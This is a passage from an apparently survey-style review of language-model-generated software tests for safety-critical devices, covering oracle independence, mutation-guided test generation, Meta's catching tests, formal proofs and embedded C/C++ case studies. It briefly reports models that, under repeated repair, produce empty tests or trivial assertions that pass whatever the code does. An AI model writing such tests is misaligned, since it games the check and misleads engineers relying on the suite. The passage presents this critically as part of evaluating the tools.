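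The pass rate was up to 5% higher than on the official tests when the model chose the inputs but a correct program supplied the expected results, and up to 40% higher when the model wrote both. On some of the hardest problems, models that solved nothing according to the official tests still passed their own tests.

The difference between 5% and 40% suggests that wrong expected results hide far more faults than poorly chosen inputs do, though it probably overstates the contrast. A model that has to work out the expected results itself may choose small, easy inputs, which would also be easier for its program to pass. Both figures are also the largest differences the researchers saw, not averages.

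Zhang and colleagues did not run one model's programs against expected results from another, so the 40% does not measure how much changing models would help. They did find that the models' wrong solutions failed similar sets of tests. Most pairs scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while the wrong solutions that people had submitted to the contests varied much more. Merging test inputs from several models caught more of those human mistakes, but a merged set is also larger, which helps regardless of where the tests come from.

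### Who wrote the tests, and how good the writer was

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen and colleagues directly compared tests from different writers. They studied programs that needed repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. An update can change a program's result without causing an error. In one example, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints 3 instead.

The study covers 73 tasks based on 60 changes documented in official release notes or similar pages. Measuring the share of wrong repairs that a check lets through requires a complete list of possible repairs, so the researchers wrote a menu of code fragments for each task. A repair is one choice from the menu for each part of the program that may change. The typical task had only about five possible repairs, and the researchers could run every one. Hidden tests determined which repairs were correct.

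A repair passed the release check if it met the task's requirements on every input in the check. The expected results came from running the old program on the old software, which works because the update should not change what the program does for its users. No model decided the right answers, so the experiment compares how well different writers choose inputs.

Adding one input from the release note to the typical inputs cut the share of wrong repairs released from 41.0% to 6.5%. The researchers had written that input, so they also asked GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, to suggest up to three. They gave it the requirement, the release note and a typical input with its old result, but not the program or the possible repairs. Its inputs cut the share to 7.0%, or to 9.0% when three inputs that happened to match hidden tests were excluded.

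These percentages depend on the set of candidate repairs. A larger set contained many obviously wrong repairs, and tests with typical inputs then let only 27.8% through. When the researchers deliberately added wrong repairs that behaved like the old program on typical inputs, 16.8% of those still passed even with an extra input from the release note, aimed at the documented change. Adding that one input nevertheless improved the results in every version.

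Chen and colleagues compared four models as test writers. Each model repaired the programs and wrote test inputs, and the researchers ran each model's tests on every model's wrong repairs. The models were GPT-5.6-luna and three that anyone can download (Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b). The table covers the 21 tasks for which all four had written at least one usable test. It shows the share of wrong repairs that passed the tests, so lower is better. Bold figures are for models that tested their own repairs.

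| Test writer | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | qwen3.6-35b's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | **0.000** | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | **0.143** | 0.179 | 0.106 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.200 | 0.257 | **0.268** | 0.021 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 0.400 | 0.157 | 0.214 | **0.234** |

On average, 16.1% of the wrong repairs passed tests from the same model and 18.7% passed tests from a different one. Using a different model therefore brought no visible benefit, and the strongest model's tests were the best or tied for best for nearly every repairer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence. They call this a hypothesis because they planned the comparison only after seeing the other results, ran no statistical test on it and had few wrong repairs in each cell.

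The comparison is even more fragile because it depends on GPT-5.6-luna. Without that model as writer or repairer, the average is 0.215 for tests from the same model and 0.156 for tests from a different one, so separation now seems to help. Ability does not explain the other three writers' results well either. Qwen3-8B was the weakest at repairs, but its tests let through a slightly smaller share on average than those of qwen3.6-35b, the best repairer of the three. The table shows that one strong model wrote good tests for every model, including itself, but it does not show that a model finds its own mistakes at least as well as another model does.

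A later stage, which the researchers did plan in advance, gives better evidence that ability matters. They had GPT-5.6-luna, qwen3.6-35b and Qwen3-8B suggest inputs for the most difficult menu. The share of wrong repairs released was 5.8%, 9.4% and 18.2% respectively, compared with 33.7% for typical inputs alone. The two weaker models had a different prompt, so ability may not account for the whole difference. Qwen3-8B often failed to produce a usable test.

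These results are compatible with those of Nogueira and colleagues. Failure overlap measures shared misunderstandings that lead two programs to the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues took the answers from the old program, so a test writer only had to think of the right input. A model can suggest a useful input without knowing the correct result.

### Model, information and expected results

A team can separate its tests from its code in three ways, which discussions of "independent" tests often conflate. It can have a different model write the tests, give the test writer different information (for instance, the requirement without the code), or take the expected results from a source other than a model's reading of the requirement. Having another company's model write the tests in a new conversation does the first and usually the second, but the expected results still come from a model's reading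 of the requirement.

Giving the same model different information helps, as the rise from 14% to 25% in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues showed. The release-note input in the study by Chen and colleagues also worked because it gave the model information about exactly what had changed. Withholding the code takes almost no effort, but the model can still misread the description in the same way twice.

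Changing the source of the expected results removes that possibility. In a separate part of their study, Chen and colleagues let three models write whole repaired programs instead of choosing from a menu. Each model also wrote one to five tests with expected results in the same answer. Many of those expected results were wrong, and the models' own tests rejected 65% of the correct programs from gpt-oss-20b, 49% of those from qwen3.6-35b and 13% of those from GPT-5.6-luna. When the old program supplied the expected results, the check with the release-note input rejected none of the correct programs.

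The models' own tests also missed faults. Of the wrong programs that passed both the typical inputs and the model's own tests, the release-note input caught 8 of 9 for gpt-oss-20b and 5 of 10 for qwen3.6-35b, but only 4 of 15 for GPT-5.6-luna. The strongest model made the fewest mistakes, but those it did make were the hardest to catch. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a check that works on a weak model's faults may not work as well on a strong model's.

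Even using a model only to decide which old results still applied let more wrong repairs through. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna mark the inputs for which the program should no longer give its old answer, and left those inputs out of one version of the check. The model tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change, and the share of wrong repairs released rose from 7.0% to 15.7%. The exclusion prevented no false alarms on that menu.

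The evidence most strongly favours using a different source of expected results, followed by different information and then a different model. This ranking combines separate experiments, none of which varied all three on the same faults. A different model is still useful, because mixing models nearly doubled the effectiveness of voting, and a stronger model may generate inputs that a weaker one misses. But a second model that reads the same requirement and supplies its own expected results is only a partly independent check. Hamidi and colleagues likewise found that assertions written from the task description still needed a person to check them. A team that has to choose should prefer a capable test-writing model to a weak one from another company.

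For an infusion pump, expected results can come from several places outside the model. A scale on the test bench can measure how much fluid the pump delivered in an hour. The hospital's pharmacy can supply the maximum rate for each drug. For functions that an update should not change, the previous version of the software can supply the expected results, as in the experiment with repairs. For a new function, an engineer may have to work out the expected results by hand, but a model can still suggest inputs the engineer would not have thought of.

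A source can be independent of the new code and still be wrong. The previous version of the pump's software may lack the same air check as the new one. If the requirement also omits that check, every model and engineer working from the requirement can agree on a dangerous answer. To find the fault, someone has to start from the ways the pump could hurt a patient and ask what the software should do about each.

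## Methods meant to make generated tests find more faults

Most attempts to strengthen generated tests change the feedback the model gets. The usual feedback is a surviving mutant, a small artificial fault that the existing tests miss. Models given surviving mutants write tests that detect more mutants, but few researchers have checked whether these tests also find more real faults.

### From a surviving mutant to a new test

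Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, set two AI agents against each other. One writes tests, and the other writes mutants that those tests miss. Their system, AdverTest, works as follows:

1. The test writer reads the program and writes a suite of tests.
2. The mutant writer reads the same program and writes mutants, each of which changes one line.
3. The system discards mutants that do not compile and runs the suite on the rest.
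4. For each survivor, the test writer sees the original line and the changed line, and writes a test that should pass on the original program and fail on the mutant.
5. The mutant writer adds new mutants on lines where earlier ones survived and on lines that no test executes.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, and the test writer gets the last turn.

Model-written tests are sometimes wrong and fail on the original program too, so AdverTest ignores those failures when it decides whether a mutant has survived. If Fail(*T*, *P*) is the set of tests in suite *T* that fail on program *P*, then mutant *m* survives when:

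```
Fail(T, m) \ Fail(T, P) = ∅
```

In other words, every test that fails on the mutant already failed on the original.

The infusion pump's four MC/DC tests left one such survivor, which replaces `or` with an exclusive or:

```
original:  if door_closed and (rate_in_range or override):
mutant:    if door_closed and (rate_in_range != override):
```

A model given both lines can determine that they produce different results only when all three conditions are true, a combination none of the four tests covers. A test of that combination with the assertion `motor == ON` passes on the original and kills the mutant.

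Chang and colleagues describe a real fault in JFreeChart, a Java charting library. One method arranges blocks in a container of fixed width, and subtracts the left block's width from the container's to find the space remaining for the right block. In the faulty version, a left block wider than the container makes the result negative, and the program throws an exception. The developers' fix uses `Math.max` to keep the result from going negative. AdverTest's first test suite had no left block that wide. Two of the 70 mutants survived it, one that replaced `Math.max` with `Math.min` and one that removed the call. AdverTest's test writer then added a test with a left block wider than the container, and this test also failed on the historical faulty version. The four other tools in the comparison missed the fault.

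### Mutants that no test can kill

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. In Python, for example, changing `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0` has no effect because a length is never negative. A system that cannot recognize these equivalent mutants wastes effort trying to kill them. No program can recognize all of them, so researchers have asked language models to judge whether a mutant is equivalent.

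A model's judgements of whether mutants are equivalent can be very poor. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, had GPT-4o mini write tests for 7,380 mutants of ten Python projects and let it label a mutant equivalent at any point. It labelled 2,427 of them equivalent. Generated tests killed all but 742 of these, and the researchers estimated from a sample of the remainder that only about 146 were equivalent. A system that discarded every mutant the model labelled equivalent would have lost more than 2,000 that a test could kill.

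Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, had more success with ACH, Meta's generator of hardening tests. ACH used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether mutants were equivalent. When the model judged a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it recognized only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Many of the equivalent mutants were trivial, because the model had returned the code unchanged or had added only a comment describing a fault it never introduced. After a simple program stripped the added comments and removed mutants identical to the original code, the figures rose to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues warn that these figures reflect how easy the mutants were to judge, so they do not show that the model is good at recognizing equivalence.

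Discarding a killable mutant is worse than wasting computing time on an equivalent one, because it can lose a test that would have caught a fault. For safety-critical code, it makes sense to discard only the trivially equivalent mutants and to stop trying to kill the others after a fixed number of attempts.

### Gains on mutants and gains on real faults

Straubinger and colleagues tested whether a model's tests kill more mutants when it uses a method called scientific debugging. The model predicts an input on which the original code and the mutant will behave differently, runs an experiment on both, draws a conclusion, and writes a test once it has found a difference. They compared this with a single request for a test and with plain retrying, in which the model is given the result of its failed test and tries again up to ten times.

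A single request for each mutant gave a mutation score of about 60%. Retrying and scientific debugging each gave about 80%. Scientific debugging cost $52 to $59 for the whole set of mutants, compared with $37 for retrying and $5 for single requests. The gain apparently came from running the tests and trying again, since the hypotheses used in scientific debugging did not raise the score further. Straubinger and colleagues scored the tests only on mutants.

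In *GEM* (2026), Celik and Mahmoud also used only mutants. Their system generates tests, repairs those that fail, shows the model up to ten randomly chosen mutants that the tests missed, and asks once for stronger assertions. They tried it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder-480B. On Python functions, mutation scores rose by about 4 to 10 percentage points, for example from 72.7% to 81.9% for Codex on a sample of 100. On easier Java tasks, where scores started near 90%, the gain was about one point, and on C++ tasks there was none. Celik and Mahmoud note that the same kind of mutants was used to improve the tests and to grade them, so the gains may partly reflect tuning to those mutants. They leave open whether the stronger tests would find more real faults, and mutation scores are an uncertain guide to that.

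Chang and colleagues ran AdverTest on 200 real faults from Defects4J and compared it with other tools, including EvoSuite and HITS. Of the earlier tools they tested that use a language model, HITS was the strongest.

| Tool | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With GPT-OSS-120B | Without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdverTest | 66.6% | 57.1% | |
| HITS | 61.4% | 33.9% | |
| EvoSuite | | | 44.4% |

EvoSuite's tests covered the most code but detected far fewer faults than AdverTest's. AdverTest's advantage over HITS was small with the stronger model and large with the weaker one. With the results for both models combined, AdverTest detected 95 faults that HITS missed, and HITS detected 57 that AdverTest missed, so a team could benefit from running both.

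To find out which part of AdverTest helps, Chang and colleagues changed the feedback on a sample of 50 faults, using GPT-OSS-120B:

| What the test writer learned | Faults detected, of 50 | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Which model-written mutants survived | 27 | 88.2% |
| Which mutants from a rule-based tool survived | 23 | 85.7% |
| That some mutants survived, without details | 20 | 77.5% |
| Which lines no test executed | 17 | 80.3% |
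| Nothing (a single round) | 13 | 68.6% |

Tests generated using surviving mutants as feedback detected ten more faults than those generated using uncovered lines, which is the best evidence here that mutants are more useful feedback than coverage. The gap between model-written and rule-based mutants is only four faults and could easily be chance.

Chang and colleagues also tried a Python version on 12 faults newer than the model's training data. It detected 7 at first, and 11 after they added a step to write mutants for lines that the tests executed but no mutant had changed. They added this step after noticing that the first version missed such lines, so 11 is probably an overestimate.

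### When the original program is wrong

All three systems treat the original program as correct. Chang and colleagues gave AdverTest the fixed version of each program, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In the JFreeChart example, the mutants altered a `Math.max` call that was the developers' repair. The faulty version has no such call to alter, so someone testing it might never get the hint about a wide left block. Chang and colleagues reply that mutants seldom fall on repaired lines, and that tests which kill simple mutants tend to catch other faults too. But Zhao and colleagues found that models write far fewer fault-detecting tests from faulty code. The 66.6% therefore measures how well AdverTest's tests catch mistakes later introduced into correct code.

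When the code is faulty, mutation feedback can even lead to tests that require the faulty behaviour. Suppose the pump's code limits the rate to 2,500 millilitres an hour when the requirement is 250. A mutant that changes 2,500 to 250 is the correct program, but the system treats it as faulty. If the mutant survives, the system prompts the model for a test that passes with the limit at 2,500 and fails with it at 250. The model could write a test that requires the pump to run at 1,000 millilitres an hour, which would fail once somebody corrected the limit.

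GEM's repair step carries a similar risk, because it sends failing tests back to the model for correction before any mutation testing.

### Meta's tests for privacy faults

To target a particular concern with ACH, engineers supply an example of a past fault, and a language model rewrites a class (a unit of code) to contain a similar one. If the existing tests still pass, ACH prompts the model to write a test that fails on the altered class and passes on the original.

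Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 Android classes in late 2024, targeting privacy faults. The model produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The equivalence judge filtered these to 4,660, and ACH generated 571 tests from them. Almost half, 277, executed no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers accepted 27 of 30 tests in a first trial and 140 of 191, or 73%, in a larger review. In the larger review, the WhatsApp team accepted 50 of 91 and the Messenger team accepted 90 of 100, a difference that Foster and colleagues attribute to team culture. The engineers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely about privacy. They often accepted the others for covering new code or an awkward special case.

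An acceptance rate measures how often engineers find a test worth keeping, not how many faults the kept tests later catch. For safety-critical software, ACH's more useful idea is to use a written concern to guide which mutants are generated. Foster and colleagues suggest that these concerns could come from regulatory requirements. A pump manufacturer could draw them from its list of hazards and ask for mutants in which the motor runs with air in the line. If the code already checks for air, the model can break that check in several ways and write tests to catch such faults, but ACH cannot reveal that the check is missing.

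### Tests meant to fail on a proposed change

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes a newer system that tests a code change before it joins the main program. The previous version serves as the oracle, so a test that passes on it and fails on the new version is a candidate catch. Most candidate catches are false alarms, because engineers usually change code to change what it does.

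Suppose an engineer tidies up the pump's rule and describes the change as "remove unneeded brackets":

```
before:  if door_closed and (rate_in_range or override):
after:   if door_closed and rate_in_range or override:
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so pressing the override now starts the motor even with the door open. The four MC/DC tests all pass on the new version, and still achieve full MC/DC on it. Meta's system would handle the change in these steps:

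1. A program trained on past changes flags this one as risky. Meta generates tests only for such changes.
2. A language model reads the code and the engineer's description, and infers that the pump should behave as before.
3. The model lists ways in which such a change could go wrong. For instance, the override might bypass the door check.
4. It writes a mutant of the old version with that mistake, and a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. The test opens the door, sets the rate out of range, presses the override and asserts that the motor is off.
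5. The system runs the test on the engineer's new version. The motor starts and the test fails, so the test becomes a candidate catch.
6. If the candidate gets through the filters for false alarms, a reviewer asks the engineer whether the motor should now run with the door open.

The engineer can answer without reading any test code. Harman and colleagues estimate that a human reviewer typically takes about eight hours to respond to a change, which leaves time for all this computing.

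The study covers 22,126 tests from several methods:

| Method | Tests | Candidate catches | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence: failed attempts at regression tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Regression tests, no need to add coverage | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Regression tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% |
| Regression tests from ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Treating the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
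| Inferring the intention and its risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

The last two methods use the code change to decide what to test. Across both, 3.8% of tests were candidate catches. That is nearly 20 times the rate of coincidental failures and about 4 times the rate for regression tests that had to add coverage or kill a mutant, but only about twice the rate for regression tests that did not have to add coverage. A candidate catch is just a failing test, so these rates do not show which method finds the most real faults.

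### Filtering out the false alarms

Meta scores each candidate catch from −1 (almost certainly a false alarm) to 1 (almost certainly a fault). Fixed rules set some of the scores. A candidate scores low if the program that runs the tests broke down, if the test used a badly made stand-in for another component, or if it depended on internal details that engineers are free to change. It scores high if a list unexpectedly became empty, or if behaviour changed when the engineer only meant to tidy the code, as with the pump's brackets.

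Language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, supply other scores. Each rates the likelihood of a fault as high, medium or low, based on the test, the record of its failure, the change and the inferred intention. The system takes the median rating. It also uses the probability that Llama assigns to "yes" or "no" when asked whether the failure was unexpected.

Discarding the candidates with the lowest model scores cut human review by about 70%. In a check of 600 candidates, more than 98% of those the models rejected were false alarms. However, the study notes that nearly all candidates are false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would do about as well on this measure. The Meta team believes the filter lost no real faults, but it did not measure how many real faults the filter kept.

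Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about apparent faults. Eight confirmed that the change in behaviour was a mistake, and four of these mistakes would have caused serious failures in service. In the other four cases, the engineers added protective code twice and abandoned the change twice. The remaining 33 alarms were false, and dismissing one took a few minutes at most.

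This is the most direct evidence that generated tests can find serious faults in working software, because the engineers responsible confirmed the faults before release. The numbers are small, though, and human reviewers might have noticed some of the faults anyway, since the tests ran soon after engineers submitted their changes.

### From Meta's servers to a pump or a brake

A company that runs software on its own servers can usually limit the harm from a fault its tests missed by quickly restoring the previous version. A brake controller cannot be rolled back during an emergency stop, and a pump manufacturer may first learn of a fault when a patient is injured. For these products, the share of serious faults that the tests miss matters most, and Meta's count of confirmed catches does not measure it.

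Tests that use the previous version as the oracle also cannot detect faults that both versions share, such as a missing air check. Comparing results on a server would not reveal a motor that stops too slowly or a sensor that sticks, because testing for those faults requires the device or a realistic simulation of it.

The method could still be useful to a pump manufacturer, which could accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer faults. Meta has limited computing time and reviewers, so it tests only risky changes and discards most candidate catches unread. Inferring intentions and risks produced at least one candidate catch for 7.9% of the changes it was tried on. At that rate, an update with 200 changes would have about 16 to investigate, few enough for engineers to check them all without a filter.

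### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the statement covers, so nobody has to choose test inputs. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model must try again. Tests have no such safeguard, so a test with a wrong assertion can pass.

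Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that pass these inputs to the libraries. For each one, the property is roughly:

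```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on x, exits normally,
    with no crash, memory error or failed assertion
```

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could try them all.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude, while building the proofs, also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too much for people to read, so the proof checker verifies them instead.

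The guarantee covers only the 239 programs, on inputs smaller than 64 MB. Another application that calls the same libraries in a different way may still crash. The guarantee also assumes that the computer behaves like the mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux used in the proofs, so it does not cover a failing memory chip. It does cover mistakes that the compiler introduced, because the proofs are about compiled code.

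For a pump, the main limit is the property itself. A pump that delivers ten times the intended dose can do so without crashing. To rule out dangerous behaviour, someone has to state what the pump must not do. Here are two possible properties, where the arrow means "only if":

```
A:  motor = ON  ⇒  door_closed and (rate_in_range or override)
B:  motor = ON  ⇒  door_closed and (rate_in_range or override) and not air_in_line
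```

The pump's original three lines satisfy A, so the checker would accept a proof of A even though the air check is missing. No valid proof of B exists for that code, and trying to construct one would lead to the case with air in the line. An attempt to prove A for the version without brackets would also fail, even if nobody had thought to test the override with the door open. Unlike a test, a proof needs no chosen inputs, but the requirement must be complete. Both A and B hold for a pump that never starts, which could be fatal to a patient who depends on the drug, so a full specification must also state when the motor has to run.

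Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this difficulty because they could turn the existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically. For most programs, a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. That proof covers correct behaviour as well as the absence of crashes, but it was possible because engineers had already written down what the code should do.

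A pump manufacturer has to write its own specification. A language model that writes the specification after reading the code may restate what the code does, including its faults, and the resulting proof will be valid but useless. The settings need a specification too, because a proof that the pump never exceeds `max_rate_ml_per_hour` remains valid even if someone sets that value to 2500.

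## Case studies in vehicles, firmware and medical devices

Most experiments on generated tests use Python or Java code that runs on an ordinary computer. The software for a pump or a brake controller is usually in C or C++ and runs on a small processor connected to sensors and motors. Before a generated test can find a fault in this software, it has to compile with the rest of the project, run without some of the hardware, and check behaviour that lasts milliseconds or hours.

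### Getting a test to compile

Autoware is an open-source driving system with more than 200,000 lines of code, mostly in C++. In *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first examined the tests written by Autoware's developers. Only 40 of the 103 packages had any, and in those packages the tests ran 803 of 2,206 functions. They missed a whole file that estimates the vehicle's position, as well as the code that reports a late message from the motion sensor.

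The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to write tests for 390 functions, and gave the models the complete source file for each. Only 22% of GPT-4o-mini's test files and 27% of GPT-4o's compiled. GPT-4o-mini's tests executed 14% of the lines, and GPT-4o's executed 11%. In the planning module, 13% of GPT-4o's files compiled.

The C++ compiler rejects a whole file if one line calls a function that does not exist, whereas Python usually reports the mistake only when it reaches that line. Wang and colleagues classified 527 compilation errors for GPT-4o-mini, of which 128 came from using parts of a class that did not exist and 97 from calling private functions, which C++ hides from outside code. Adding the right headers, dependencies and examples of how other code calls each function raised GPT-4o's share of compiled files to 33% and its line coverage to 23%. On functions that the developers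 had never tested, only 16% of files compiled with the same method, and line coverage was only 7%.

Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues (2026), in *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests*, got much further by letting models correct their mistakes. They worked on openSIL, firmware that sets up the memory controllers and other parts of an AMD chip when a computer starts. It is not medical or vehicle software, but it has the same kind of strict build rules and close ties to hardware. Their system works as follows:

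1. OpenAI's o4-mini drafts a test, and GPT-4.1-mini writes simple replacements for neighbouring functions.
2. The firmware's own build system compiles the test.
3. If compilation fails, o3 reads the error messages and makes a small edit.
4. Once the test runs, o3 receives a list of the lines it did not execute and tries to reach them.
5. The system stops when coverage reaches 90% or stops improving, or when it runs out of attempts.

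The generated tests compiled for 73 of 76 functions. The usual problems were missing headers and missing or duplicate function definitions, which have little to do with what a test checks. Average line coverage was 74% without the list of missed lines and 99% with it, though the 99% comes from a subset of 48 functions.

One openSIL function turns bytes into hexadecimal text, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A generated test used only inputs that produce digits, so the line that produces letters never ran. The list of missed lines prompts the model to add an input that produces a letter. Line coverage then reaches 100% whether or not the assertion expects the right letter. Like GEM's repair step, the system also edits tests that fail, so it could remove a correct assertion.

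Repeated repair can also leave tests that check nothing useful. Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, let four models repair their tests up to ten times on one component of SAP HANA, a commercial database with about 40 million lines of code. GPT-5's first attempts compiled for 27% of the source files, and repair raised this to 87%. When the prompt included header files, which declare the functions and types that the source code uses, the final share was 98%. But later repairs often produced empty tests or trivial assertions, especially from the weaker models. One test, which would pass whatever the database did, created a standard C++ list containing 10, 20 and 30 and checked that the list contained those numbers.

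Giving the model existing project material helps the generated tests compile and run. In *EmbC-Test*, Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues (2026) generated tests for embedded C software at the German company Hydac Software. For each requirement, their tool finds related code and earlier tests and sends them to one of two unnamed cloud-hosted models. With this material, 84.5% of the tests ran successfully, compared with 50.5% without it. The generated tests covered at most 67% of the lines, while the company's manual suite, refined over months, covered 93%.

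Two experts reviewed tests from the best-rated configuration and accepted 39% unchanged and 56% subject to modifications. From these ratings, Harnot and colleagues estimate that testing a library with 57 requirements would take 19 hours instead of 57. Like Meta's acceptance rates, these ratings do not measure how many faults the tests would catch. The prompts contain both the requirement and the implementation. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, this combination made generated tests much worse at detecting faults.

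### Running on a PC instead of the device

Developers cross-compile embedded software, which means they compile it on a PC to run on the device's different processor. Testing on the device is slow, so they often also compile the code for the PC and run most of the tests there. Bach and colleagues ran their tests on a Windows machine.

The two compiled programs can behave differently. For example, the pump might multiply a rate of 250 by a running time of 200 minutes and store the result, 50,000, in an ordinary C integer. On a PC, that integer usually has 32 bits, which is enough. On some small processors it has 16 bits and cannot exceed 32,767, so the result typically wraps round to −15,536. A test with this input and the correct expected result would then pass on the PC, even though the pump computes a negative volume.

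Hardware registers cause another difference. A register is a fixed memory address through which a program controls a device or reads its state. The pump might stop its motor like this:

```
MOTOR_CONTROL = STOP;
while (MOTOR_STATUS != STOPPED) { }
```

On the pump, the motor's electronics set `MOTOR_STATUS`. Nothing sets it on a PC, so the test has to replace it with an ordinary variable. If the test sets that variable to `STOPPED` in advance, the loop ends immediately and the test passes. On a real pump with a broken status circuit, the value may never change, and the program will wait in the loop without responding to anything else.

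A model can write a test for this case if it knows that the register might fail. That information is usually in the chip's manual or the hazard analysis rather than in the C code.

### Stubs that replace the behaviour under test

A stub is a simple replacement for a function that the code under test calls. For the pump, a stub for the air sensor could be one line:

```
bool air_in_line(void) { return false; }
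```

The stub lets the rest of the pump's code compile and run without a sensor, but no test that uses it can reveal a fault in the real `air_in_line`. If the real function reports no air whenever the sensor is disconnected, those tests will all still pass.

Bach and colleagues distinguish shallow stubs, which exist mainly to make a test compile, from deep doubles, which imitate another module well enough to make the program follow a chosen path. Many openSIL functions call other modules through a table of function addresses that the firmware installs at start-up. In a test, a deep double supplies its own table and its own success or error code, so the test would not detect that the start-up code had installed the table for the wrong chip.

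Coverage feedback makes this problem harder to notice. When a line remains unexecuted, a common repair is to change what a test double returns until the function reaches that line. The double may then return a combination of values that the real hardware never produces, but the coverage report still counts the line as executed. Reusing the project's own doubles would be safer if they are accurate, but it made large openSIL functions harder to cover. Their average line coverage fell from 94% to 80%, and the median number of repair attempts rose from 6 to 9.5.

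Vehicle software has the same difficulty. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) studied three modules from the truck maker Scania, including one that switches on the brake lights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the code, not tests, and a verification tool checked it against formal specifications. To analyse each module alone, the researchers used plain variables in place of its calls to the database through which modules exchange signals. This left the module's own logic unchanged, but if another module wrote the supply voltage in millivolts and the brake-light module read it as volts, no check on the isolated module would find the mistake.

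The practical remedy is to run some tests with the real parts connected. A manufacturer could test most of the pump's logic with stubs, but test the air sensor, its driver and the stop command together on the device.

### Behaviour that unfolds over time

A Scania control unit runs each module once every 10 milliseconds, and the oil-level module warns the driver only after the level has been low for a set time. A test that calls the module once cannot trigger that warning, whatever oil level it uses.

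Industrial controllers, which run production lines and other plants, work in similar cycles called scans. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Suppose a pump controller with a 10-millisecond scan must stop the motor if the air sensor sends nothing for 200 milliseconds. The motor has to stop by scan 20. A test that checks only that the motor is on at scan 1 and off at scan 30 passes even if the motor stops at scan 25, 50 milliseconds too late, or briefly restarts at scan 27.

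*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) presents a benchmark of 301 programming tasks for such controllers. The benchmark compares a generated program's outputs with a hidden reference program's at every scan, because a program that matches at selected scans can still produce wrong outputs between them.

A fixed list of inputs is not always enough, even with a check at every scan. When a controller starts a conveyor belt, the boxes move, which changes what the sensors report next. *PLCWorld* (2026) therefore connects generated controller programs to a simulated plant. It records task success and safety violations separately, because a machine can finish its job and still do something dangerous. Both benchmarks evaluate programs written by models, but generated tests for controllers would need the same kinds of checks.

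Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026), in *STMutants*, asked models to write tests for industrial controllers. They collected 11 programs of 38 to 211 lines, including a traffic-light controller and a tool changer, and made 108 usable mutants. Some mutants remove a "not" from a condition, which in alarm logic can silence a safety interlock. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote a test suite for every program, then predicted which mutants would be killed.

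The models correctly predicted whether their tests would kill a mutant 86.1%, 94.4% and 86.1% of the time. Kabir and colleagues call this "mutation detection accuracy", but it doesn't measure how many mutants the tests killed. A model whose tests killed only half the mutants would score 100% if it correctly predicted which half. The figures show that the models could often work out what a small change to a short program would do, but a team deciding whether to trust the tests needs to run them on the mutants.

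### Code that the models have never seen

Manufacturers keep most pump and brake software confidential, so it is unlikely to be in models' training data, whereas Defects4J and other public collections may be. Bekmyradov investigated how much this matters by comparing SAP HANA with LevelDB, a small open-source database library from Google. Both are written mainly in C++ and use the same test framework. Neither is safety-critical, but the comparison is the most direct evidence here on confidential code.

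The table shows the mutation scores when the models wrote complete test suites from scratch.

| Model | LevelDB, source code only | SAP HANA, source code only | SAP HANA, with headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 10.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 2.4% | 10.6% |

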